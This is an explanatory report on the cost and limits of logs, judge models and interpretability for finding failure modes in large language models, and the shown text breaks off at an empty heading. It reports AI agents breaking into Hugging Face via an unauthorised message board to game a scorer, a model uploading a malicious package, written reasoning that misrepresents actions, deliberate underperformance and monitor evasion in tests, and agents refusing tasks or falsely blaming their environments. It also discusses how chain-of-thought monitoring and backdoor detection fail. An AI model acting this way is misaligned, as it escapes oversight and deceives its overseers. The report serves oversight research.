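# Limits of logging and white-box analysis for finding failure modes in very large language models

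## What are logging and white-box analysis, and what is a failure mode?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies offer these programs as chatbots, coding assistants and agents that carry out tasks over many steps. When a model behaves in a way its developer did not want, the developer has two basic sources of evidence. One is the log, the stored record of what went into the model and what came out. The other is the model's internal computation, and white-box analysis means reading or changing the numbers in it. This report tests the claim that, for today's largest models, logging and white-box analysis are both expensive and both give limited understanding of how a model fails.

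### How a model turns tokens into output

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers, then does arithmetic on these lists. The arithmetic depends on the model's parameters, a far larger set of numbers that are set by training rather than by hand and stay fixed while the model is in use. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that researchers start with random values and give the model one objective, to predict the next word in a snippet of text. After each attempt, an algorithm nudges the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely, and training repeats this trillions of times. Later stages of training reward some kinds of answer over others.

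The arithmetic runs through a stack of layers. Each token has a running list of numbers that passes through all of them, and researchers call this list the residual stream. A layer takes the list as it stands, computes something from it and adds the result back in. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens the stream to a shared memory: because a layer adds to the list instead of overwriting it, later layers can still use what earlier layers put there. Inside a layer, the attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then works on each token separately. For one token, leaving out some rescaling steps:

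list after the layer = list before it + attention's contribution + feed-forward network's contribution

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. The model converts the last layer's activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes these steps mathematically. The software around the model picks one token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a 500-token answer takes 500 rounds.

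Many current models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning consists of ordinary tokens from the same loop. Tool calls do too. The model writes a request in a fixed format, for instance to run a command or search a database, and ordinary software carries it out and feeds the result back in as more input.

For example, an invented service handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, and its model fails in one particular way in 3 of every 100,000 of them. The model's parameter count follows from its layer sizes. In a standard design, the attention part of each layer has about 4 × 10,000² parameters and the feed-forward network has about 8 × 10,000², for a total of about 1.2 billion per layer.

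| The example service (invented) | |
|---|---|
| Conversations per day | 1,000,000 |
| Tokens per conversation | 2,000 |
| Tokens per day | 2 billion |
| Layers | 100 |
| Numbers in one activation | 10,000 |
| Activation numbers per token, all layers | 1,000,000 |
| Parameters | about 120 billion |
| Conversations with the failure | 3 in 100,000, or about 30 a day |

This is large without being extreme. Quanta Magazine puts large models at billions or even trillions of parameters.

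### What a log holds and what white-box access adds

A log of the example service would hold, for each conversation, the developer's standing instructions to the model, the user's messages, the written reasoning, the tool calls with their results, and the answers. The record of one conversation or task is called a transcript. For agents, *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* (Shbita, Gentile and colleagues, 2026) recommends splitting the transcript into small units, such as a single tool call or stretch of reasoning, so that an engineer can see which kind of step keeps going wrong.

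Whether reading a model's chain of thought counts as looking inside the model depends partly on definitions. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, presents chain-of-thought monitoring as a way to stop treating advanced AI as a "black box". *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), an account of research at the AI developer Anthropic, classes reading outputs and written reasoning as black-box methods and reserves "white-box" for techniques that inspect activations. Lindsey's usage is clearer, because written reasoning is output and may not match the computation that produced the answer.

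The terms "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted them for outside inspectors of AI systems. Black-box access lets an inspector choose inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of the candidate tokens. White-box access covers the parameters, activations and gradients, and includes the right to train the model further. Gradients measure how much a result would change if a given number changed slightly. The paper also defines "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, code, documentation and internal test results. This material often matters as much as the model itself for finding out where a behaviour came from.

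White-box access lets researchers experiment on a model as well as read its internal activity. They can record activations from one prompt, insert them into the model's processing of another, and see how the answer changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats such intervention as the dividing line between describing a model and establishing causes. A simple classifier can show that a fact is present in the activations, but only changing the activations can show that the model uses it. People can't interpret the raw numbers, so researchers have built tools to translate them, including sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and the natural language autoencoders introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026).

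### Failure modes, and three different jobs

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a failure case as a single test on which the model gives an incorrect output, and a failure mode as a recurring pattern of such cases with a common error mechanism or cause. Under this definition, a failure mode reflects how the model fails, not just what the question was about. Shbita and colleagues give examples from date problems: some models confuse BC and AD, some are regularly off by one, and some make mistakes with days of the week. These errors all concern dates, but each plausibly needs its own fix.

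Huang and colleagues study only questions with a checkable answer, which keeps their evidence clear but excludes many failure modes. Flattery and unauthorised actions can also be failure modes, though there is no correct answer to check them against. So can faults that emerge only when a model works inside a larger product. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists fifteen of these, including wrong tool calls, reasoning that drifts over many steps, and changes in behaviour between model versions. A usable definition of a failure mode is therefore a recurring kind of unwanted behaviour with a common trigger or cause.

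Developers try to discover, detect and explain failure modes. Discovering a failure mode means finding one that nobody had thought to look for. Detecting one means recognising new instances of a known failure mode, ideally as they happen. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a common setup in which one advanced AI agent reviews the actions and reasoning text of another. Explaining a failure mode means finding out why it occurs, which can mean identifying the part of training that produced it or the internal computation that carries it out.

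A harmless episode at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, shows how different detection and discovery can be. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that, after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. Detection then took only a word count, which showed that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. The count didn't help with discovery, because nobody had a reason to count those words until the researcher noticed them.

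It did not explain anything by itself either. OpenAI got its first real clue after GPT-5.4, when it found that responses in the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style setting, made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent per response under that setting as elsewhere. OpenAI then compared training answers that mentioned the creatures with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. The habit also increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions, and examples containing it turned up in later training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI found the cause, and it had the habit too.

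OpenAI's account doesn't mention reading activations. People noticed the habit, measured it with the log, and used training records to trace it to a reward that encouraged it. This explains where the habit came from, but not what happens inside the model when it chooses the word "goblin".

### Why a model's log is unlike a software log

Programmers do the same three jobs on ordinary software, where a log helps them much more. Suppose a shop's website charges a customer twice. The log has a line for each charge, and an engineer can trace that line to the instruction in the code that wrote it. The engineer reads the instruction, submits the same order again and steps through the program one instruction at a time until a wrong value appears. This works because a person wrote each instruction for a purpose. In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,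 observes that an ordinary program does something because a human specifically programmed it, while generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credits to his co-founder Chris Olah.

An entry in a model's log can't be traced back to a readable instruction. An engineer at the example service can rerun the conversation and halt the model after layer 40, where each token has 10,000 numbers. The model computed these from the previous layer's numbers using 1.2 billion parameters, none of which a person wrote or labelled. There is also no short list of instructions that ran, because a model of this plain design uses nearly every parameter for every token. Quanta Magazine compares the full readout to a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on every neuron, and adds that the numbers still "don't add up to an explanation".

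Engineers therefore fall back on experiments. Shbita and colleagues worked on a model that wrote GraphQL database queries with about 20% accuracy. Better prompts raised this only to 27%. When they added the test questions to the training data, accuracy reached 96%, and they concluded that the model had lacked exposure to such queries. The inference is reasonable, though a model can also reach 96% by memorising the questions. Their model had 8 billion parameters, a fifteenth as many as the example service's model, and retraining to test a hunch is much easier at that size.

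A log sometimes leads straight to a probable cause. *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026), by the research group Transluce, examines why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored below its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, on a test of command-line tasks. Transluce used a tool for analysing transcripts and found the likely answer in under an hour. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for the older one, and the instructions had never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model timed out, the newer one scored 7 percentage points higher. The problem was tractable because the decisive event, a timeout, happened in ordinary software around the model and so left a readable trace.

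### The case for looking inside

Casper and colleagues made the opposing case in January 2024, when, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading models could do little more than send inputs and read outputs. They compared this to judging software without reading or modifying its source code. Their central argument is that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but cannot, without further assumptions, show that one is absent, and there are far too many possible inputs to try. They added that gradients make the search for failure-inducing inputs more efficient, and that tracing a fault to particular components helps developers repair it more precisely.

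The source-code comparison overstates the benefit of white-box access, which provides a model's parameters but no source code. One of their examples also overstates the benefit. In it, an auditor worries that a model panders to users who reveal their politics. They argue that if no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had identified as conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any set of sample answers. That is true, but the user's politics are stated in the text, so a capable model's activations will almost certainly encode them whether or not they affect its answer, and the test would rarely give the reassuring result.

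*Black-Box Access is Insufficient* is about what auditors should be allowed to do, so someone can accept its argument and still think white-box work is resource-intensive and incomplete. Casper and colleagues themselves called scaling up thorough analysis an open challenge. Later in 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* put more weight on black-box access. It proposed this access as the minimum for any audit because queries are easy to repeat and the results faithfully reflect how the system would behave in practice, but it left open when an auditor needs more.

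By November 2026, work by Barez and colleagues supported parts of both positions. They describe behavioural testing as fast, inexpensive and scalable, which counts against the idea that every method that works from outside the model is expensive, although running a test set takes much less work than storing and reading a million conversations a day. They also warn that two models with identical outputs may compute them in very different ways, and that a model may recognise a test and adjust its behaviour. They consider internal analysis necessary for finding intentions that a model's outputs conceal and for verifying that a capability is absent. But internal analysis takes a lot of computing and researcher time, its explanations are often incomplete, and most methods for tracing a computation explain a single token, while the behaviour of interest may span thousands. They regard these limits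 as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers.

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully understand how its models work, but its programme has since narrowed. Lindsey's December 2026 update prioritises safety uses within 6 to 18 months, chiefly catching misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

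## What does it cost to record and read every interaction?

Text takes up little space. Anthropic's *Pricing* page equates one token with roughly four characters of English, so the example service's 2 billion tokens a day come to about 8 GB. OpenAI's *Pricing* page lists searchable storage at $0.10 per gigabyte per day. At that rate, each day's log adds 80 cents to the daily bill, and keeping a full year of logs costs about $290 a day. Storing the activations too would take far more space, because it would mean keeping a million numbers for every token.

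Reading costs far more. If people spent five minutes on each conversation, reading a single day's traffic would take about 83,000 hours, or a full day's work for more than 10,000 people. Developers therefore give the first reading to a judge model, a language model that reads transcripts and labels or scores them. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, a judge would read the day's text for $2,000. That was a realistic price for a small model until July 2026, when OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, to 20 cents per million input tokens (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). At the new price, the same reading costs $400, or $200 at the half price OpenAI charges for batch jobs, which don't need an immediate answer.

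A judge also needs instructions, and it has to write a verdict. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, a paper on Anthropic's tool for summarising conversations, allowed 300 tokens of instructions and a 100-token answer per conversation. With the same allowances, and the 50% batch discount that both companies offer, the example service would pay:

| Judge model | Price per million tokens, in / out | Cost per day | Cost per day in batch |
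|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $580 | $290 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $2,800 | $1,400 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $22,400 | $11,200 |

The last price comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. Even with Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on sale, reading a conversation would cost only about 2 cents. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* lists classifying customer interactions among the jobs that "can become economical to run broadly" at the new prices.

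Careful reading costs more than quick reading. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that a weak model monitors a stronger agent better when it can use more computation on each case, and that the extra computation helps more when the monitor can also see the agent's chain of thought. If Luna wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning about each conversation instead of a 100-token verdict, its batch bill would rise from $290 to about $1,430 a day, which is still affordable for a company of this size. For ordinary chat, then, storage and machine reading are mostly inexpensive, but the time people spend checking what the judge flags is expensive.

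### The false-alarm problem

Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. The service has about 30 failures a day, so the judge catches 27. It also flags 1% of the 999,970 ordinary conversations, or about 10,000 of them:

share of flags that are real = 27 / (27 + 10,000) = 0.27%

Most of this judge's flags are false, even though it wrongly flags only a small share of ordinary conversations, because those conversations outnumber failures by more than 33,000 to one. Checking all 10,027 flags at five minutes each would take about 836 hours, or 31 hours for each real failure among them. For half the flags to be real, the judge could wrongly flag only about one ordinary conversation in 37,000.

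A second, stricter judge helps a great deal because it reads only what the first one flagged. Claude Fable 5.2 could do this for about $225 a day. The table shows the results if the second judge keeps 90% of the real failures it receives and either 1% or 10% of the false alarms.

| | Flags left per day | Real failures | Share real | Hours to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge only | 10,027 | 27 | 0.27% | 836 |
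| Second judge keeps 1% of false alarms | about 124 | about 24 | 20% | 10 |
| Second judge keeps 10% of false alarms | about 1,024 | about 24 | 2.4% | 85 |

The 1% row is probably too optimistic because it assumes that the two judges' mistakes are unrelated. When one language model misjudges a conversation, another is more likely to misjudge it too. The second judge also can't recover the three failures that the first one missed, and it misses about three more. A developer could make the first stage cheaper, for instance by using a small classifier that reads activations the model has already computed, but the same arithmetic would apply to the classifier's errors.

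These numbers are less discouraging for discovery than for detection, because one recognised example may be enough. A reviewer reading random conversations would need to read about 100,000, taking 8,300 hours, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A reviewer reading random flags from the first judge would need to read about 1,100, taking 93 hours. So the judge makes the search about 90 times shorter, even though 99.7% of its flags are wrong. But this only works if the judge flags the failure, and a judge with narrow instructions won't flag something nobody thought to describe.

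### Sampling and judging

Random samples are good for estimating how often a common failure happens, but they often miss rare ones. A sample of 10,000 conversations has only a 26% chance of containing an example of the service's failure. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends drawing extra transcripts from rare but important categories. For agents, the guide, written by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI, the evaluation group METR and elsewhere, suggests looking at runs that hit a limit or a tool error. It also suggests looking at successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found an unintended shortcut.

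In their worked example, agents scored lower than expected on a set of hacking exercises. The researchers read some of the poor runs and saw agents declining steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. They searched the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which found a few cases but missed refusals that were worded differently. They then had a judge model sort the transcripts into four categories, from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal. Early on, the judge sometimes continued the hacking exercise instead of grading the transcript. When the team reviewed the results, they also found agents that gave up and called the task unsolvable or blamed the test environment, so they widened their definition of an indirect refusal. People discovered this failure mode by reading transcripts, and the judge then detected it in the remaining ones.

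On 400 transcripts labelled by a researcher, the judge scored an F1 of 0.998 for detecting refusals and picked the right category out of four 99% of the time. F1 combines the share of real cases caught with the share of flags that are real, and 1 is perfect. These results are excellent for refusals, but they don't carry over to rarer failures. The example service's judge would score 0.94 on a test set split evenly between failures and ordinary conversations, and about 0.005 on live traffic, where failures are rare. A set of 400 is also too small to establish a very low false-alarm rate. Even if a judge made no mistakes on 400 ordinary transcripts, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.75%, which would mean 7,500 false alarms a day.

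Validation is also a recurring expense. Dubois and colleagues warn that models respond differently to the same instructions, so a developer who changes the judge model has to validate the whole setup again. They also report that judges sometimes describe content that isn't in the transcript. Requiring the judge to cite the relevant lines reduces this and gives a human reviewer something to check.

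### Summarising and clustering

Unlike a judge, which needs a question to answer, Anthropic's Clio, introduced in December 2024, was built to find patterns nobody had thought to ask about. A small model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. Software turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings, and groups neighbouring descriptions together. A stronger model then names and summarises the groups and arranges them in a hierarchy for staff to browse. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations of about 1,000 tokens each, including $45 for writing the descriptions.

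Clio's developers tested it on 19,476 artificial chats with known topics. It put 94% of them in the right one of 20 categories, against 5% for random guessing. On chats about harmful subjects, with 18 categories, accuracy fell to 84%. The developers attribute part of this drop to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also lowered the quality of the artificial chats. In a separate check of 200 real conversations, human reviewers found 96% of the summaries accurate. The main error was leaving out some requests in long conversations that covered several topics.

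Clio found things that Anthropic's other systems had missed. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the paper, describes a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. The violation was visible only in the pattern across accounts, because no single conversation broke the rules. Clio also found harmful content that existing classifiers sometimes missed when users asked for a translation. Most of these discoveries concern misuse by people, though, and grouping conversations by what the user wanted can scatter examples of the same model failure across hundreds of unrelated topics. An analyst can ask about the model's behaviour instead, but needs some idea of what to ask.

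Clio's privacy rules also make rare failures harder to find. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like Clio's, gives the example of discarding groups with fewer than 50 chats. With that cutoff, a one-day run would discard the example service's 30 failures even if Clio grouped them perfectly.

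Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights. Its *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a spring 2026 pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies, each covering roughly 250,000 conversations. At Clio's 2024 rate, the computing for one such study would cost about $120, or more if the conversations were long. Yet Anthropic found the pilot slow and resource-intensive because it took work to protect users' privacy and the researchers' independence. The results also depended heavily on how researchers worded their questions, and mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations. Anthropic's own staff deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks. The outside groups practised on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude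 conversations.

Transluce's Docent and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect Scout instead let the analyst read the transcripts. In Docent, a database query, which is fast and gives the same result each time, selects transcripts for a language model to read. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* gives the example of asking whether the agent in each transcript tried to open files that don't exist, then grouping the answers by root cause. Dubois and colleagues used Inspect Scout, which the Institute built with the non-profit Meridian Labs, for their refusal study. The software runs text searches or judge models over transcripts and compares the results with human labels. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* documentation, it scales to thousands of transcripts. That is enough for a laboratory's tests, but the example service produces a million conversations a day, so its developer would have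 to sample or filter them first.

### Why agents are harder to read

Machine reading is cheaper for chat than for agents, whose transcripts can be much longer. A conversation on the example service has 2,000 tokens. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)* reports that a single agent transcript can have hundreds of thousands. If the service ran a million agent tasks a day at 200,000 tokens each, reading them would cost at least $20,000 a day at Luna's batch price and $1.6 million a day at Fable 5.2's standard price. Storing each day's log would still cost only about $80.

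Dubois and colleagues say that judges also often struggle with long transcripts, a problem known as "lost in the middle", and that how quickly reliability falls with length is an open question. They allowed each of their hacking runs up to 2.5 million tokens, more than twice what Anthropic's current models can take in at once. Splitting a transcript into pieces, or reading only the tool calls, makes judging cheaper and often more accurate. But a judge that sees one piece at a time can miss an agent contradicting a plan it made hours earlier.

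A judge can save money by skipping tool output, which makes up much of an agent's transcript and is mostly routine, but it would sometimes miss decisive evidence. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful tasks, error messages in the tool output exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark". This gave the models a way to detect that they were being tested, and researchers noticed only later.

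Some of the evidence may not be in the transcript. When an agent stops work and says its test environment is broken, a judge can't tell whether this is an excuse or an accurate report without knowing the state of the environment. Developers can record file changes and network requests alongside the text, and add notes on how a task is meant to be solved, but they have to set this up before the run. When several agents work together, each one's transcript may look reasonable even though the failure lies in how the agents interacted. Inspect Scout can handle transcripts from several agents, and transcripts in which the software has replaced earlier messages with a summary to save space. If only the summary survives, a judge can't check it against the original messages.

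### What a developer may not keep or read

Conversations contain a lot that users would not want a stranger to read. In a sample of 5,000, Tamkin and colleagues found that about 10% held information that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. After the first round of summaries, the figure was about 1.5%, and they found none in the final group summaries. These judgements came from an automated auditor that had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples. Anthropic lets a small number of employees read conversations for limited purposes, such as enforcing its usage rules. Most analysts see only the groups, and outside researchers in the 2026 pilot never saw raw text.

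Contracts remove other conversations from view. The Clio study left out accounts with zero-retention agreements, under which a provider agrees not to store what customers send. It also left out business customers, including everyone who reaches Claude through the programming interface, because it was a study of individual use. These gaps are systematic, so a failure that appears only when a company connects the model to its own software might never occur in the remaining conversations, however many a judge reads. If the contract permits it, a scanner can label a conversation as it happens and keep only the label, but nobody can then check whether the label was right.

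European law both requires some logging and limits how long companies can keep personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation allows them to keep it only as long as its purpose requires, and gives people a right, with exceptions, to have it erased. For systems it classes as high-risk, the AI Act requires automatic recording of events, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The recording duty covers events that help identify risks, not necessarily every word of every conversation. Once a company deletes a conversation, its engineers can no longer use it to check when a newly discovered failure began, or replay it through a later model to see whether the failure is still there.

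## Which failures does even a complete log miss?

Deletion and privacy rules leave gaps that a developer could in principle close. Other failures would stay hidden even if the example service kept every conversation forever and had a judge read them all.

### Failures too rare to turn up

Some failures escape by chance. If a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, one random conversation is free of it with probability 1 − p, and n random conversations are all free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, that probability has to fall to 5%:

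(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The shortcut works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For the example service's failure, n is 100,000. Reading 1% of one day's traffic gives a 26% chance of catching a case. Reading 1% every day for ten days raises the chance to 95%, but the failure will have happened about 300 times by then.

| Prevalence | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of one case | Time when reading 1% of traffic | Time when reading everything |
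|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 days | 43 minutes |
| 3 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 10 days | 2.4 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 300 days | 3 days |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 82 years | 300 days |

For a complete log, the bottom row matters most. A failure that occurs in one conversation in 100 million would happen three or four times a year at this service, so even someone who read every conversation carefully might not see it in the first few months. That is tolerable if the failure is a rude answer, but much less so if an agent deletes a customer's files.

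One case may not be enough either, since a reader can easily mistake a single odd answer for a fluke. To have a 95% chance of including at least three cases, a sample must be large enough to contain 6.3 on average, or 210,000 conversations for the example failure.

By the same formula, if n random conversations contain no case, the 95% upper bound on the prevalence is about 3 / n, because anything more common would have shown up at least once in 95% of such samples. A sample of 10,000 with no cases is therefore compatible with 300 failures a day, ten times the true number. These figures assume that the reader recognises every case. With a judge that catches 90% of cases, the required sample rises from 100,000 conversations to about 111,000, and the judge's false alarms also have to be checked.

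### Situations nobody has created yet

The upper bound holds only for traffic that resembles the sample, because prevalence depends on what users do as well as on the model, and users' behavior changes. Suppose the example model corrupts every file in an obscure format that no customer uses. The failure's prevalence is zero, and a complete log contains no trace of it. Then a large customer adopts the format, and the failure appears thousands of times in a day.

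Developers worry most about unwanted behaviour that needs a particular trigger. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report that draws on interviews with 25 experts, examines how people's ability to audit, monitor and investigate AI systems could decline. In an accompanying note, Taylor adds that failures the model itself is unaware of are usually much harder to catch. One example is an isolated backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a specific input sets it off. Until then, neither the log nor the model's written reasoning contains any sign of it.

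An unreleased model has no user log. Its predecessor's log shows what people are likely to ask, but the answers in it come from a different model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that a model's relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If so, a long clean record from one model is little evidence of how the next will behave.

Developers can fill part of this gap by running the new model on realistic tasks before release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent. A failure that never appeared in a run of that size could still occur in as many as 1 in 18,000 tasks, or about 56 times a day in a service that handles a million tasks a day. Even this bound assumes that customers' tasks resemble those of OpenAI's staff.

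The distinction between old and new models may blur. Today's models stay fixed while in use, but Taylor and colleagues expect that future systems might keep updating their parameters between sessions. Two customers could then be using models that had diverged, and a log showing no failures in one would be weak evidence about the other.

### What happened, and why

When a failure does reach the log, the log records what the model did and which words came before it. It does not record the cause, as the most thoroughly investigated incident of 2026 shows.

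In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board the agents had set up without permission.

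The investigators established from these records that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart from one another had used the board, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. An unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. The investigators also traced the agents' behaviour to impossible exercises. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be broken into by the intended route. Agents stuck with such a target looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many recognised that this was out of bounds, and their written reasoning included a wish to help their "peers".

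That partial explanation is useful because a developer can remove impossible exercises, but it doesn't explain why the models reacted to them this way. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they took assignments from strangers on a message board. It is also unclear why the agents expected the scorer to read their actions but seemed unconcerned that it might read their thoughts. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have known that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, picked up the indifference during training, or inferred it from the ExploitGym paper. These explanations would all produce much the same transcripts, so reading more transcripts would not distinguish between them.

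An experiment might have revealed what the log did not, but the investigators could not run the research model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers had no access to it either. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks such an inquiry needs the ability to run the models and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and classifiers that search the training data for similar incidents. For a deeper inquiry, METR would add experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour goes away. A log of the incident would not include most of these. Explaining OpenAI's goblins, a much simpler case, also required training records.

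A chain of thought often contains a reason for an action, but that reason may not be the cause. Anthropic examined an incident in which its model Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The model wrote repeatedly that it believed it was in a simulation, although its environment offered clear evidence that it was on the real internet. It may have sincerely held this mistaken belief and acted on it, or it may have been willing to upload the package even without it. The transcript reads the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires changing what the model believes and seeing whether it still acts.

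### Reasoning that is never written down

Monitorability is how well a reader can tell what a model is doing from its chain of thought. It depends partly on how much the model has to write. A model can do only a limited number of reasoning steps in one forward pass, the single run through its layers that produces a token. When a problem takes more steps, the model has to write intermediate results as tokens and read them back, and those tokens end up in the log. A stronger model can do more steps in each pass, so fewer problems force it to write intermediate results.

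Anthropic raised this concern about Claude Mythos Preview in the model's April 2026 system card, the safety document that accompanies it. According to monkfrom.earth, a personal blog that quotes the card, Anthropic warned that the model's stronger reasoning within a single forward pass made it more plausible that misaligned planning could go on without appearing in the text. The blog also reports that in tests where Mythos Preview carried on with compromising actions, its visible reasoning did not match what it did in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These percentages don't measure how often each model misbehaved, but they suggest that when Mythos Preview did, its written reasoning was a poor guide to its actions.

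OpenAI reported a similar decline in September. The system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as saying that monitorability fell from GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and has more control over what it writes there. Forkast reports the card's scores for that control as 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. More control is useful for some purposes, but a monitor works best on a model that cannot control what its reasoning reveals.

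OpenAI also tested Astra by pushing it to evade its monitors. Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors when asked to carry out certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI notes that it found no sign of hidden messages inside innocent-looking reasoning, which suggests that evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also notes that the findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade. They show that Astra can hide things, but not whether it does so unprompted.

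In OpenAI's simulation on Codex tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. But the number of flags depends on the monitor as well as the model. If a monitor caught 80% of one model's misbehaviour and 40% of its successor's, the flags would halve even if both models misbehaved equally often. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, so a real improvement seems the more likely explanation. The flags alone cannot establish this, because OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor.

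The reason for the decline is disputed. Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, in which a model passes its internal numbers through some of the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token, so it can compute for longer without writing. OpenAI attributes little or none of the lost monitorability to this, but *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* doubts that. The cause matters because a developer can decide against an architecture, but has no such choice if monitorability falls simply because models become more capable. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain of thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing".

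Taylor and colleagues had reached a similar view in May, before Astra's release. They call the chain of thought the most informative monitoring signal available, but argue that its usefulness depends on properties of today's models that are likely to erode. They count more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, including a shift from storing memories as text to storing them as lists of numbers, which would remove another readable part of the record. Their experts disagreed about whether models that reason without text will become dominant. If they do, a log will still hold the model's actions. Taylor and colleagues regard monitoring actions alone as a minimum, which is adequate when an act is obviously harmful, such as deleting a database, but not when it looks like ordinary work. They see white-box methods as a promising backstop that is not yet mature enough to make up for what action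 monitoring misses.

### Missing and unreliable records

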